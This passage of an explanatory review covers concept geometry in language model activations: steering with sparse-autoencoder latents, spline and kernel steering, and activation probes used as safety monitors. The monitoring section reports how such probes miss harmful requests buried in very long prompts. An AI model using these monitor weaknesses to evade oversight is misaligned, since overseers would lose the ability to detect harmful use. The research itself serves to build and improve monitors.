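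In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels explain much of this result. The original test used descriptions of the latents written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents whose activity predicts a tag, removed those with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

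With these changes, latents in Gemma 2 performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights for the purpose, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting may be unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

The two results are compatible. The earlier test measured how well latents steer towards the concepts in their automatic descriptions. The later test used only the best-matched pairs of latents and concepts, so it shows that some latents steer well, but not that a typical one does. The later result may be more relevant to a practitioner who can choose freely among thousands of latents, but it is less useful to someone who needs a particular concept for which the dictionary has no good latent.

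### What happens when researchers remove a latent

Even if latents steered a model well, that would not make them the model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders performed about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and simple probing. If that is right, success at these tasks is weak evidence that training has found anything real.

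Hoang and colleagues tested how consistently latents affect the output. They removed the same latent from the SAE's reconstruction in many different contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. If a latent were a unit with one fixed effect, these changes would point in roughly the same direction. That was rare in all three types of SAE they examined in Gemma 2 2B.

The pattern depended on the latent's role. Latents for facts, such as which country a city belongs to, more often had organised effects, but these usually covered several directions. Latents for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects. A latent that helps copy a word should have a different effect for each word and could still be a genuine part of the mechanism, so the scattered effects are weaker evidence than they seem against these latents being the model's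 own units.

In some cases, several latents appear to share a single function. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three nearly perpendicular latents in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Steering against any one of them left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but steering against all three at once kept only the sentence structure and filled it with placeholder words.

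Subtracting the three latents' directions together produced placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, while random directions that distorted the activations equally did so in only 6 of 2,400. The effect therefore depends on the specific directions, not just on three vectors pushing harder than one. But the method subtracts a large fixed vector whether or not the latents are active, so it doesn't prove that the model normally needs them to write a recipe.

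The same study shows that a latent's label can depend on how strongly the model is steered. Without steering, the model called itself an AI or used a similar disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Moderate steering along the "disclaimer" latent replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only some of those answers were fully coherent. Stronger steering removed the disclaimers completely. These effects could not have been predicted from a label based on the texts that activate the latent most strongly.

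### Dictionaries with larger units

If many concepts have several dimensions, one remedy is a dictionary whose entries have several dimensions too. A mixture of factor analysers is a statistical model of this kind. It divides activation space into regions and fits an affine subspace to the activations in each region c:

h = b_c + L_c·q + noise

The offset, directions and coordinates play the same roles as in the subspaces that Appapogu and colleagues fitted for animals and countries, but the model finds the regions without labels.

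The results so far are modest. Bhalla and colleagues tried a model they list as MFA, the usual abbreviation for this method. It explained about 55% of the variance in Llama's activations, compared with 84% or more for the ordinary SAEs, and they left it out of their main analysis. One figure for one model doesn't establish what the method can achieve, and its units could still be meaningful despite the low reconstruction accuracy.

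A more basic problem is that such a mixture assigns each activation to a single region, while a text usually involves several concepts at once. Describing every combination of seven weekdays and twelve months takes 84 regions, whereas separate units for days and months would need only 19. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries that represent activations as averages of landmark points. If every activation is the sum of a point from one manifold and a point from another, perpendicular one, then landmarks that fit the data well can't lie close to the first manifold unless the second manifold passes close to zero. Such landmarks describe combinations of concepts rather than individual concepts. One possible solution is to give each concept its own set of landmarks and add up the results.

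Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, keep the idea of adding up latents but make each latent a quadratic function of the activation. For two perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, such a latent could compute

(a·h)² + (b·h)²

The latent measures the squared length of the activation's projection onto the plane spanned by a and b. This value is the same at every point on a circle in that plane centred on the origin, so one latent can register that a weekday is present, whichever day it is. The latent's weights specify the plane, and the activation's position in it gives the day.

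Such a latent would also remove one source of disagreement between training runs. Rotating a and b within their plane does not change the sum, so two runs that learned different axes for the same plane would still have found the same unit. This does not show that training reliably finds such planes in a language model, and Bhalla and colleagues did not include bilinear autoencoders in their comparison. Stitching and retraining with new seeds would be suitable tests, since a dictionary of planes could also omit concepts or merge two of them.

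## How should steering follow from the shape of a concept?

Adding a steering vector moves an activation along a straight line, and raising the strength moves it further. This is enough when a concept's values also lie on a line. If they lie on a curve, the straight path leaves the curve, and later layers receive activations that the model would rarely produce by itself. The harm depends on how far the path strays from the curve and on what information those layers use from the activation.

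### From Monday to Thursday

On the idealised weekday circle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday is

h(t) = (1 − t)·Monday + t·Thursday, with t going from 0 to 1

The two days are 154 degrees apart, so halfway along, the path is only cos(77°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. It also passes the days in between quickly. Tuesday and Wednesday are the nearest days for about 29% of the straight path, compared with 67% of the arc. Shorter moves cause less trouble:

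| Steering from Monday to | Distance from the centre halfway | Share of the straight path nearest to the days in between | Share of the arc nearest to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.90 | none in between | none in between |
| Wednesday | 0.62 | 38% | 50% |
| Thursday | 0.22 | 29% | 67% |

What a model does near the centre depends on its later layers. If those layers use only the angle, as experiments on Mistral by Engels and colleagues suggest, the answer still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, but over a shorter part of the path. If they compare the activation with a separate direction for each day, every day scores low. Halfway to Thursday, no day scores above 0.20, whereas an ordinary Tuesday activation scores 1 on the Tuesday direction. The model might then answer with a random day or with something that is not a day.

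### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal components and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through the averages.

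They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. Taking the square root of every probability makes it possible to measure the distance between two outputs p and q as an ordinary straight-line distance:

distance(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

To steer from one answer to another, the researchers replaced the activation with 50 points in turn, either on the straight line between the two averages or on the spline. In the second case they interpolate the position along the curve, so if s(u) is the point at position u, the path is

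h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

Along the spline, probability moved steadily from each value to the next. Along the straight path, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

A path's output energy measures how unnatural the path is. It accumulates the distance between the model's output p at each point and the closest output q on the output curve. This distance is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less.

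| Task | Distance correlation, spline | Distance correlation, straight | Energy, spline | Energy, straight | Reverse test R², recovered path | Reverse test R², straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

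The main result is that energies are about 2.8 times lower along the spline on average, with a similar advantage in all four tasks. The absolute values are harder to interpret. If 0.34 is the average distance along the path, the steered weekday outputs typically overlap by e^−0.34, or 71%, with natural ones. For ages, the same calculation gives an overlap of only 0.5% even along the spline. Either the energies for ages are on a different scale, or steering along the spline also produces outputs far from natural ones.

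The first two columns show how well distances between activations match distances along the output curve. The method would produce correlations close to the reported 0.999 in any case, because both splines run through the values in the same order, so distances along both grow with the number of steps between two values. Two splines drawn in the same order through randomly scattered points that are equally far apart would also give a correlation near 1. The interventions are therefore much better evidence than the correlations.

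In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues took a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce it. These activations followed the activation spline more closely than a straight line did, although the match was modest when the concept was age. The R² used to measure the match counts only directions in which the spline path varies, so the recovered activations could also differ from the spline in other directions.

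The same approach works for surfaces. In one experiment, researchers assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring nodes. Earlier work had shown that a model's activations come to reflect such a grid while it reads the walk. The researchers fitted a smooth sheet through the 25 average activations and steered along one of its two coordinates. Depending on the coordinate, the model's predictions moved up or down within a column or sideways within a row. Straight paths again caused jumps. For both this grid and a 9-by-9 cylinder, distances along the fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs.

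They also steered a small video model that predicts the next frame of a car climbing out of a valley. On the straight path, the car blurred or seemed to be in two places, while on the curved path it moved smoothly uphill. These frames are more convincing than the distance measurements, because the researchers calculated the output distribution from the distances between activations, so the two were partly guaranteed to match.

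### What the straight line gets right

Both paths start and end at the same averages, so they work equally well for making the model answer "Thursday". The results differ only if steering stops partway. The jump from Monday to Thursday is a flaw only if one wants to see Tuesday and Wednesday in between.

"Natural" here also means close to a curve fitted to the model's own outputs on the same type of question. Closeness to that curve doesn't measure whether the steered model can still write a good essay or follow instructions. The tasks have small, closed sets of answers, and the researchers know the order of the values in advance. Layer 28 is late in a 32-layer model, where the activation already largely represents the answer, so a close match with the output is less surprising than it would be at layer 8.

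Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering more generally as a search for the shortest path, where the choice of method is a choice of how to measure length. If every step costs the same, the shortest path is straight. To follow the data instead, one can make steps through sparsely populated regions more expensive:

cost of a small step = ‖step‖ / √(α·density + β)

Here the density is high where the model's activations are common, and α and β are constants. The shortest path then stays close to the data. The formula requires no ordered labels, so in principle it would also apply to concepts such as politeness. But estimating a density in thousands of dimensions is very hard, and the researchers used labelled averages and splines in their language experiments. A third option is to measure a step by how much it changes the output.

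### Steering a belief about numbers

Steering along a straight path can change something other than the intended quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model long series of random numbers from a normal distribution, for example with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

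They then tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The mean reached 500, but the standard deviation of the predictions was far above the intended 100. Moving along a spline through the average activations kept it much closer to 100. A plausible explanation is that the halfway point makes the model mix the distributions for 300 and 700, since an even blend of the two would also have a mean of 500, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224.

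Sarfati and colleagues used linear probes to identify the mean from the activations with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, but steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 also distorted the predictions. Steering along a smooth sequence of directions, interpolated from probes for nine means, kept the spread roughly constant, but only between 300 and 500.

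In another experiment, they gave the model 1,000 numbers with mean 300 and then switched to mean 700. The model adjusted its mean quickly, but its predictions became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model makes broad predictions even without steering when the evidence changes. A broad prediction with a mean of 500 is the wrong result for someone who wants a standard deviation of 100, but it isn't necessarily unnatural for the model.

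The researchers also tried to predict the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other. The predictions did not match the real averages. A well-fitted curve for each quantity is evidently not enough to steer both at once, which requires data for their combinations.

### Bending the path without labelled values

For most behaviours, researchers have texts with and without the behaviour but no ordered values through which to draw a curve. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, look for curvature in such data by training several autoencoders on the activations. An autoencoder gives each activation h a short code z and rebuilds h from it. They pick 500 random pairs of activations and average the ratio

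R = (shortest distance along the learned surface) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

They found values of R well above 1 that differed between concepts such as power-seeking and self-awareness, and concluded that activation space is not flat. The ratio can't show this by itself, because its two distances use different units. If the decoder multiplied every code by 3, the surface would be flat but R would be 3. Measuring both distances in activation space would avoid this problem. On the weekday circle, for example, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line between them, while the arc from Monday to Tuesday is only 1.03 times as long.

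Their steering method doesn't depend on R. It maps activations into a space of polynomial features with kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can capture curved structure. If φ is this map and z the direction between the class averages in the new space, the steered activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + (h − φ⁻¹(φ(h)))

A straight step in the new space becomes a curved step in the old one. The last bracket adds back whatever the map loses, so h stays unchanged when α is zero. The inverse φ⁻¹ has no exact formula, so the method uses an approximation.

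Raval and colleagues steer with polynomials of degree two or three, and report better results than with linear steering for several behaviours in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On artificial data from patches of a sphere, the advantage grew with curvature, and the steered points deviated up to three times less from the surface. That test suits their method because a sphere is a quadratic surface. The more strongly curved spheres were also smaller, so the same straight step overshot them by more.

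A related method allows a different direction for every activation. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, score an activation x by how much more similar it is to examples with the desired behaviour than to examples without it:

score(x) = average of k(x, b) over desired examples b − average of k(x, a) over undesired examples a

The kernel k measures similarity, and steering moves x in the direction that raises the score fastest. If k(x, y) is the dot product x·y, that direction is the difference in means for every x. A Gaussian kernel decreases with distance, so nearby examples count most.

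Kernel-based steering helps when the desired behaviour comes in several forms. Suppose that activations with the behaviour cluster at −2 and +2 along some axis, and those without it are centred on 0. The difference in means is zero, so it gives no direction for ordinary steering. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the pull on an activation at 0.5 is more than four times as strong towards +2 as towards −2, so the activation moves to the nearer cluster. Abdullaev and colleagues report that the method matches or outperforms existing ones. But the activation's starting point determines which cluster it moves to, so the method is less suitable when someone wants one particular value. It also has to compare each activation with the stored examples while the model runs.

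Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, make no assumptions about a concept's shape. They train small additions to the attention weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for many concepts. The additions stay fixed after training, but their effect varies with context because attention does. On the AxBench benchmark, the method scored higher overall than prompting in all six models they tested. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.52 against 1.24, and its answers expressed the concept more clearly but were less relevant to the original instruction (1.58 against 1.80). The method is closer to fine-tuning than to adding a vector, since it changes weights and needs a large training set. Its success shows that context matters, but not whether the concepts lie on curves.

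### One vector, different results

A steering vector often works on one input and fails on another. If curvature is the cause, the failures should be systematic, so the step from Monday to Tuesday should fail in the same way whenever the starting day is Thursday. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes instead that the failures come from overlap between concepts in a crowded space. It describes the surroundings of each input as a cylinder whose central axis is the main path along which the concept changes. Only some sectors of the plane around the axis, the sensitive ones, activate the concept quickly.

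A rough formula conveys the idea. Suppose a steering vector has a component s along the axis and a component r perpendicular to it. If θ is the angle between the perpendicular component and the sensitive sector, the effect is about

s + r·cos θ

The angle θ differs between inputs because each contains a different mix of other concepts. The second term may average out to zero over many inputs, but for a single input it can double the effect or cancel it. This fits Gao's conclusion that average trends are reliable even though individual outcomes are not.

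Gao reports sensitive sectors around inputs for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. In one example, the user asks for help with a crossword while the steering pushes towards C++ syntax. In some sectors the model soon starts explaining data types, while in others it keeps talking about crosswords. A stronger perpendicular push makes the concept appear earlier but also makes the text break down earlier. Pushing only along the axis gives the most stable output.

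The hypothesis has limited practical use so far, because researchers can predict the strength of the perpendicular effect from the axis, but not the position of the sensitive sector. It does suggest a way to tell overlap from curvature, which is to group the inputs by their current value of the concept, such as the starting day. If the results become consistent within each group, curvature is the likelier cause. If they still vary, the cause is probably something else in the input.

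The geometry of sparse autoencoder latents partly predicts how strongly one must steer with them. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient at which steering with a latent raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this coefficient with crowding, measured as the latent's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents in more crowded regions tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model, but it disappeared at the deepest layer they tested in the 2B model.

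Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering along one latent also moves the activation along its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour. But the neighbours could equally promote unwanted behaviour, and Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects. They tested only refusal, with a keyword classifier that detected 57.5% of real refusals. Crowdedness predicted the order of the latents but almost nothing about their coefficients. It can help decide which latents to try first, as the signal-to-noise ratio can for a difference in means, but it doesn't replace testing at several strengths.

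### Do geometric methods win on ordinary behaviours?

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 23 steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers took 500 concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder labels. Each concept had 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. A language model judged how clearly the steered answers expressed the concept. They also tracked eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, general knowledge and mathematics, and changes in bias and refusal.

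No method that changes activations had a stronger effect than prompting without causing more side effects. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

The study includes several methods motivated by geometry. Spherical steering rotates an activation towards a target direction without changing its length. ODESteer moves the activation in many small steps, using a non-linear function of the current activation to compute the direction of each step. HiDRA steers in a space with more dimensions than the original. The next table shows how much each method improved an overall score on English prompts for 50 concepts. The score combines ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, each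 from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR (learned directions at every layer, strength adapts to each token) | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT (learned subspaces) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| HiDRA | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| ODESteer | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Spherical steering | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Difference in means with random labels | −0.01 | 0.03 |

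The three geometric methods did worse than a plain difference in means, and in the larger model spherical steering did no better than random labels. A-PSR and LoReFT did far better, but both train on the desired answers instead of deriving a direction from statistics. The overall score also leaves out side effects. In the larger model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

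Yang and colleagues did not test manifold steering, so these results don't refute it. They also did not test Curveball steering, though they list it in their catalogue. The goal for each concept was to make an answer mention it, which is a matter of degree with no sequence of values to follow, so a curve has little to contribute. The settings may also explain part of the poor results, since the researchers varied only each method's strength and applied most methods at layer 20 alone. Still, this comparison offers little evidence that a curved path would improve steering towards politeness or honesty.

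### Choosing an intervention

Prompting is the first thing to try. Steering is worth the extra effort when someone needs to adjust the strength of an effect continuously, cannot rely on the model to follow instructions, or wants to learn how the model represents a concept. The best intervention depends on the desired change, and the concept's shape matters more for some changes than for others.

**Adding one vector** suits concepts that are present to a greater or lesser degree. It needs two sets of texts that differ only in whether the concept is present. A hundred texts in each set may be enough if the signal is clear, but a weak signal can require thousands, according to the earlier formula for sampling error. Yang and colleagues found that difference in means kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR needed more data to approach its full performance.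 One should test several steering strengths, look at results on individual inputs as well as the average, and check performance on tasks unrelated to the concept.

**Setting coordinates in a subspace** suits a change to one particular value. It is patching with P projecting onto the concept's subspace and the average activation μ for the desired value as the source:

h′ = h + P(μ − h)

Replacing an activation's coordinates in a subspace with the average coordinates for the target value moves it to the same place in that subspace from every starting point, unlike adding a fixed vector. The edited activation also ends up at an average intensity, however strongly the text expressed the concept before. This method requires enough labelled texts for every value to give stable averages, and a subspace in which patching is known to change the model's answer. For a concept such as emotion, the coordinates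 could be valence and arousal. The method doesn't need a curve, because the target is already a known point.

**Following a curve** becomes useful for values in between and for relative changes, such as "one day later" or "ten years older". No single vector does this for every starting point on a circle, but a step along the curve does:

h′ = h + s(u + Δ) − s(u)

Here u is the position on the curve closest to h, and Δ is the desired change. The last two terms replace the old point on the curve with the new one and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

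Steering along a curve requires labelled texts for values in a known order, spaced closely enough to capture the curve's bends. A spline may not be necessary, because straight segments between neighbouring average activations stay within 0.10 of an ideal circle of radius 1 for the seven weekdays and within 0.03 for the twelve months. A curve with ripples, such as the month circle in some models, requires more values. Steering along a surface requires averages across both coordinates, such as the 25 nodes in the smaller grid experiment.

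Before relying on a curve, a researcher can fit it to the average activations for some of the known values and check whether it passes near the averages for the values left out. Steering to those points on the curve should then produce the left-out values. As a control, the researcher can also draw a curve through the same averages in a shuffled order. This curve also passes through real activations, so if steering along it works as smoothly as steering along the ordered curve, the order of the values explains none of the success.

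## How should monitoring follow from the shape of a concept?

A monitor computes a score from a model's activations while the model runs, and either raises an alarm or reports a value. The right design depends as much on which of these it has to do as on the concept's shape. An alarm only has to separate two groups of activations, and one direction can often do that even when the concept is a curve.

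### Alarms and values

On the idealised weekday circle, a monitor can detect the weekend with one direction, pointing halfway between Saturday and Sunday. Both days project to 0.90 on it, Friday and Monday to 0.22, and the other days to less than zero, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates the weekend perfectly. This works because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, and a straight line can cut any run of neighbouring values off a circle.

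An alarm for Monday and Thursday is harder. The straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the one from Tuesday to Sunday, so no straight boundary in the plane separates Monday and Thursday from all the other days.

One direction is still enough if the alarm can use two cut-offs. Along the direction halfway between Monday and Thursday, both days project to 0.22, Tuesday and Wednesday to 0.90, and the remaining days to −0.62 or less, so a band from −0.2 to 0.5 contains only the delivery days. Two cut-offs would also suit an alarm for emotionally extreme text, which has to respond at both ends of a valence axis.

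Extra dimensions can make a single cut-off work again. Suppose the activations also contain the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which go around twice as fast. The score

0.45·cos(θ − 77°) − 0.5·cos(2(θ − 77°))

is then a projection onto one direction in four dimensions. It gives Monday and Thursday 0.55 and every other day less than 0.1. Real weekday circles do leave the plane, as Modell and colleagues found in Mistral, so a linear probe may succeed on real activations where the idealised circle suggests that it should fail.

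In an extreme case, thirty animal categories sit at the corners of a simplex, all equally far apart. They span 29 dimensions, yet one direction can separate any group of them from the rest. If any two animals are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, the gap between the group and the rest is 1.02 for an alarm that detects one animal and 0.37 for an alarm that detects any of fifteen, so the second alarm tolerates much less noise.

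A monitor can separate night from day with one direction, but it needs two coordinates to report the time of day. If the times of day lie on a circle of radius 1 and each coordinate has noise of 0.2, the typical error in the angle is about 11 degrees, or 46 minutes.

### Probe designs and their costs

The simplest monitor is one linear probe with a cut-off. To limit false alarms to 1%, a developer sets the cut-off at the score that only 1% of harmless texts exceed. No more complex monitor does better when the activations with and without the concept are Gaussian with the same covariance.

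If the concept has several sub-kinds, a developer can train one probe for each and raise an alarm when any of them responds. Suppose two equally common sub-kinds each shift activations by three standard deviations, in perpendicular directions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single probe along the direction halfway between them detects 42% of cases. Two probes, one for each sub-kind, detect 67%, even though each needs a stricter cut-off to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%.

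A low-rank probe computes all its scores from a few projections. It is useful for telling several values apart, but for a yes-or-no alarm it has no advantage over a single direction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, take a concept's subspace from the weights of such a probe, keeping one direction fewer than there are classes. A probe for the seven days of the week therefore yields six directions even if the days lie in a plane, because the number of directions depends on the number of labels rather than the concept's shape.

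A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of coordinates:

score = b + w·h + hᵀQh

A quadratic probe, whose score includes the term hᵀQh for an activation h, can detect a concept that changes how widely activations spread, or one whose values fall inside a band. For d coordinates, the symmetric matrix Q has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. A version with fewer parameters uses only a few directions uᵣ, each with a weight λᵣ, and replaces hᵀQh with the sum of squared projections Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)².

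A monitor can report a value by projecting the activation onto the subspace that contains a fitted curve, finding the nearest point on the curve and returning that point's position along the curve. A large distance to that point suggests that the text contains none of the known values or that the reading is unreliable.

Without constants, these designs need the following numbers of weights for activations with 4,096 dimensions:

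| Design | Weights |
|---|---|
| One direction, with one or two cut-offs | 4,096 |
| Two coordinates, enough for a position on a circle | 8,192 |
| Position on a curve in six dimensions, stored as 150 points | about 25,000 |
| Ten linear probes for ten sub-kinds | 40,960 |
| Linear probe plus 64 squared projections | about 266,000 |
| All quadratic terms | about 8.4 million |

Computing time is rarely a reason to choose one of these probes over another. A model with 8 billion parameters uses roughly that many multiplications per token, so even the full quadratic probe would add only about 0.1% to the computation. The amount of labelled data is a tighter limit. With 87,000 training texts, the full quadratic probe would have nearly 100 weights to fit for every text, while the version with 64 squared projections would have about three.

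### Linear against polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested whether richer probes detect harmful requests better. Their probe extends the sum of squared projections to higher powers:

score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ·(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5, and each power has its own 64 directions. Training starts with the linear probe, freezes it, adds the quadratic terms, freezes those, and so on. This produces nested probes, so a monitor can stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute higher terms only for uncertain cases. On Gemma 3 27B, this approach often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

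The data came from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples. Each probe received the average activation over all tokens of a prompt. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful prompts detected (recall):

| Model | Linear | Bilinear (quadratic terms only) | Small neural network | Polynomial |
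|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe in every model, but by at most 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, sampling error is around 0.8 points, although testing both probes on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The change from validation to test data matters far more, as every linear and polynomial probe scored between 95 and 99 on held-out prompts from the training collection but 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set.

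Gains on particular kinds of harm can be larger than the average gain. In one layer of Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals, and on social stereotypes and discrimination. These kinds of harm may lie off the main direction that a single probe learns. If so, a separate linear probe for each might do equally well with far fewer weights, but Oldfield and colleagues did not include that baseline.

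The polynomial probe's advantage was also larger on some data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts of which about 7% are toxic, it detected 82.2% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others. The linear probe detected 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%, so a different cut-off can't explain the polynomial probe's better results. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the polynomial probe detected 90.0% of the harmful texts and the linear probe detected 85.4%, but both wrongly flagged about a third of the permitted texts. These errors arise partly because the datasets define harm differently. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers harmless, but the polynomial probe flagged it.

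These gains show that something non-linear helps, but not which shape the concept has. The best hint about the shape is that the polynomial often failed to improve on the linear probe when it had only one direction for each power. Oldfield and colleagues recommend at least about 32, so a non-linear response along a few directions was evidently not enough. However, a polynomial with so few directions may also be harder to train, and 32 useful directions could belong to several separate kinds of harm as easily as to one curved representation.

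### Combining the tokens of a text

A monitor that scores a whole text also has to combine the activations of many tokens into one number. The method of combining them can matter more than how many directions the monitor uses.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic conversations and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including doctors' notes and messages about mental health. They compared several ways of combining tokens, among them taking the average, the maximum or the last token. The probe they chose was an attention probe, which learns two directions:

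score = Σ (weight of token j)·(v·hⱼ), with weights proportional to exp(q·hⱼ)

In an attention probe, the direction v measures how serious each token seems, and q sets how much that token counts. At 4,096 dimensions, the two directions take 8,192 weights, as many as reading the two coordinates of a circle would. But q is used only to weight tokens, so an attention probe that beats a single direction is not evidence that the concept needs two dimensions. In this study, the attention probe was only slightly better than simple averaging.

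The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the six datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model used as a monitor detected 55%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones in 100,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend such a probe as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a slower monitor.

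More suitable data improved the probes without any change in their geometry. Just 32 labelled examples from conversations like those in the test set noticeably improved them, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model.

The effect of combining tokens is most obvious in very long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which ordinary code surrounded a harmful request.

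| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
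| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The first two rows use linear probes that are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine scores, yet the share of long attacks missed falls from 99.1% to 1.7%. Averaging fails because a 500-token request makes up less than 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest moving average keeps the signal, but it also gives a harmless text many more chances to exceed the cut-off. The probe in the fourth row computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and then takes the highest, which largely avoids both problems.

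On short attacks, where a request is less diluted, the attention probes missed 9 to 10% and the averaging linear probe missed 14%. The attention probes may do better partly because they read the activations non-linearly, first passing each one through a small neural network. But they also weight the tokens differently, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Testing whether a concept's shape matters would require keeping the rule for combining tokens fixed and changing only the number of directions or the order of the polynomial.

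Random variation in training also complicates comparisons between probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times with different starting weights and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Choosing this run over a typical one lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while switching from the averaging linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by 3.9 points. A difference of 0.8 points is still large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar designs if a developer trains each only once.

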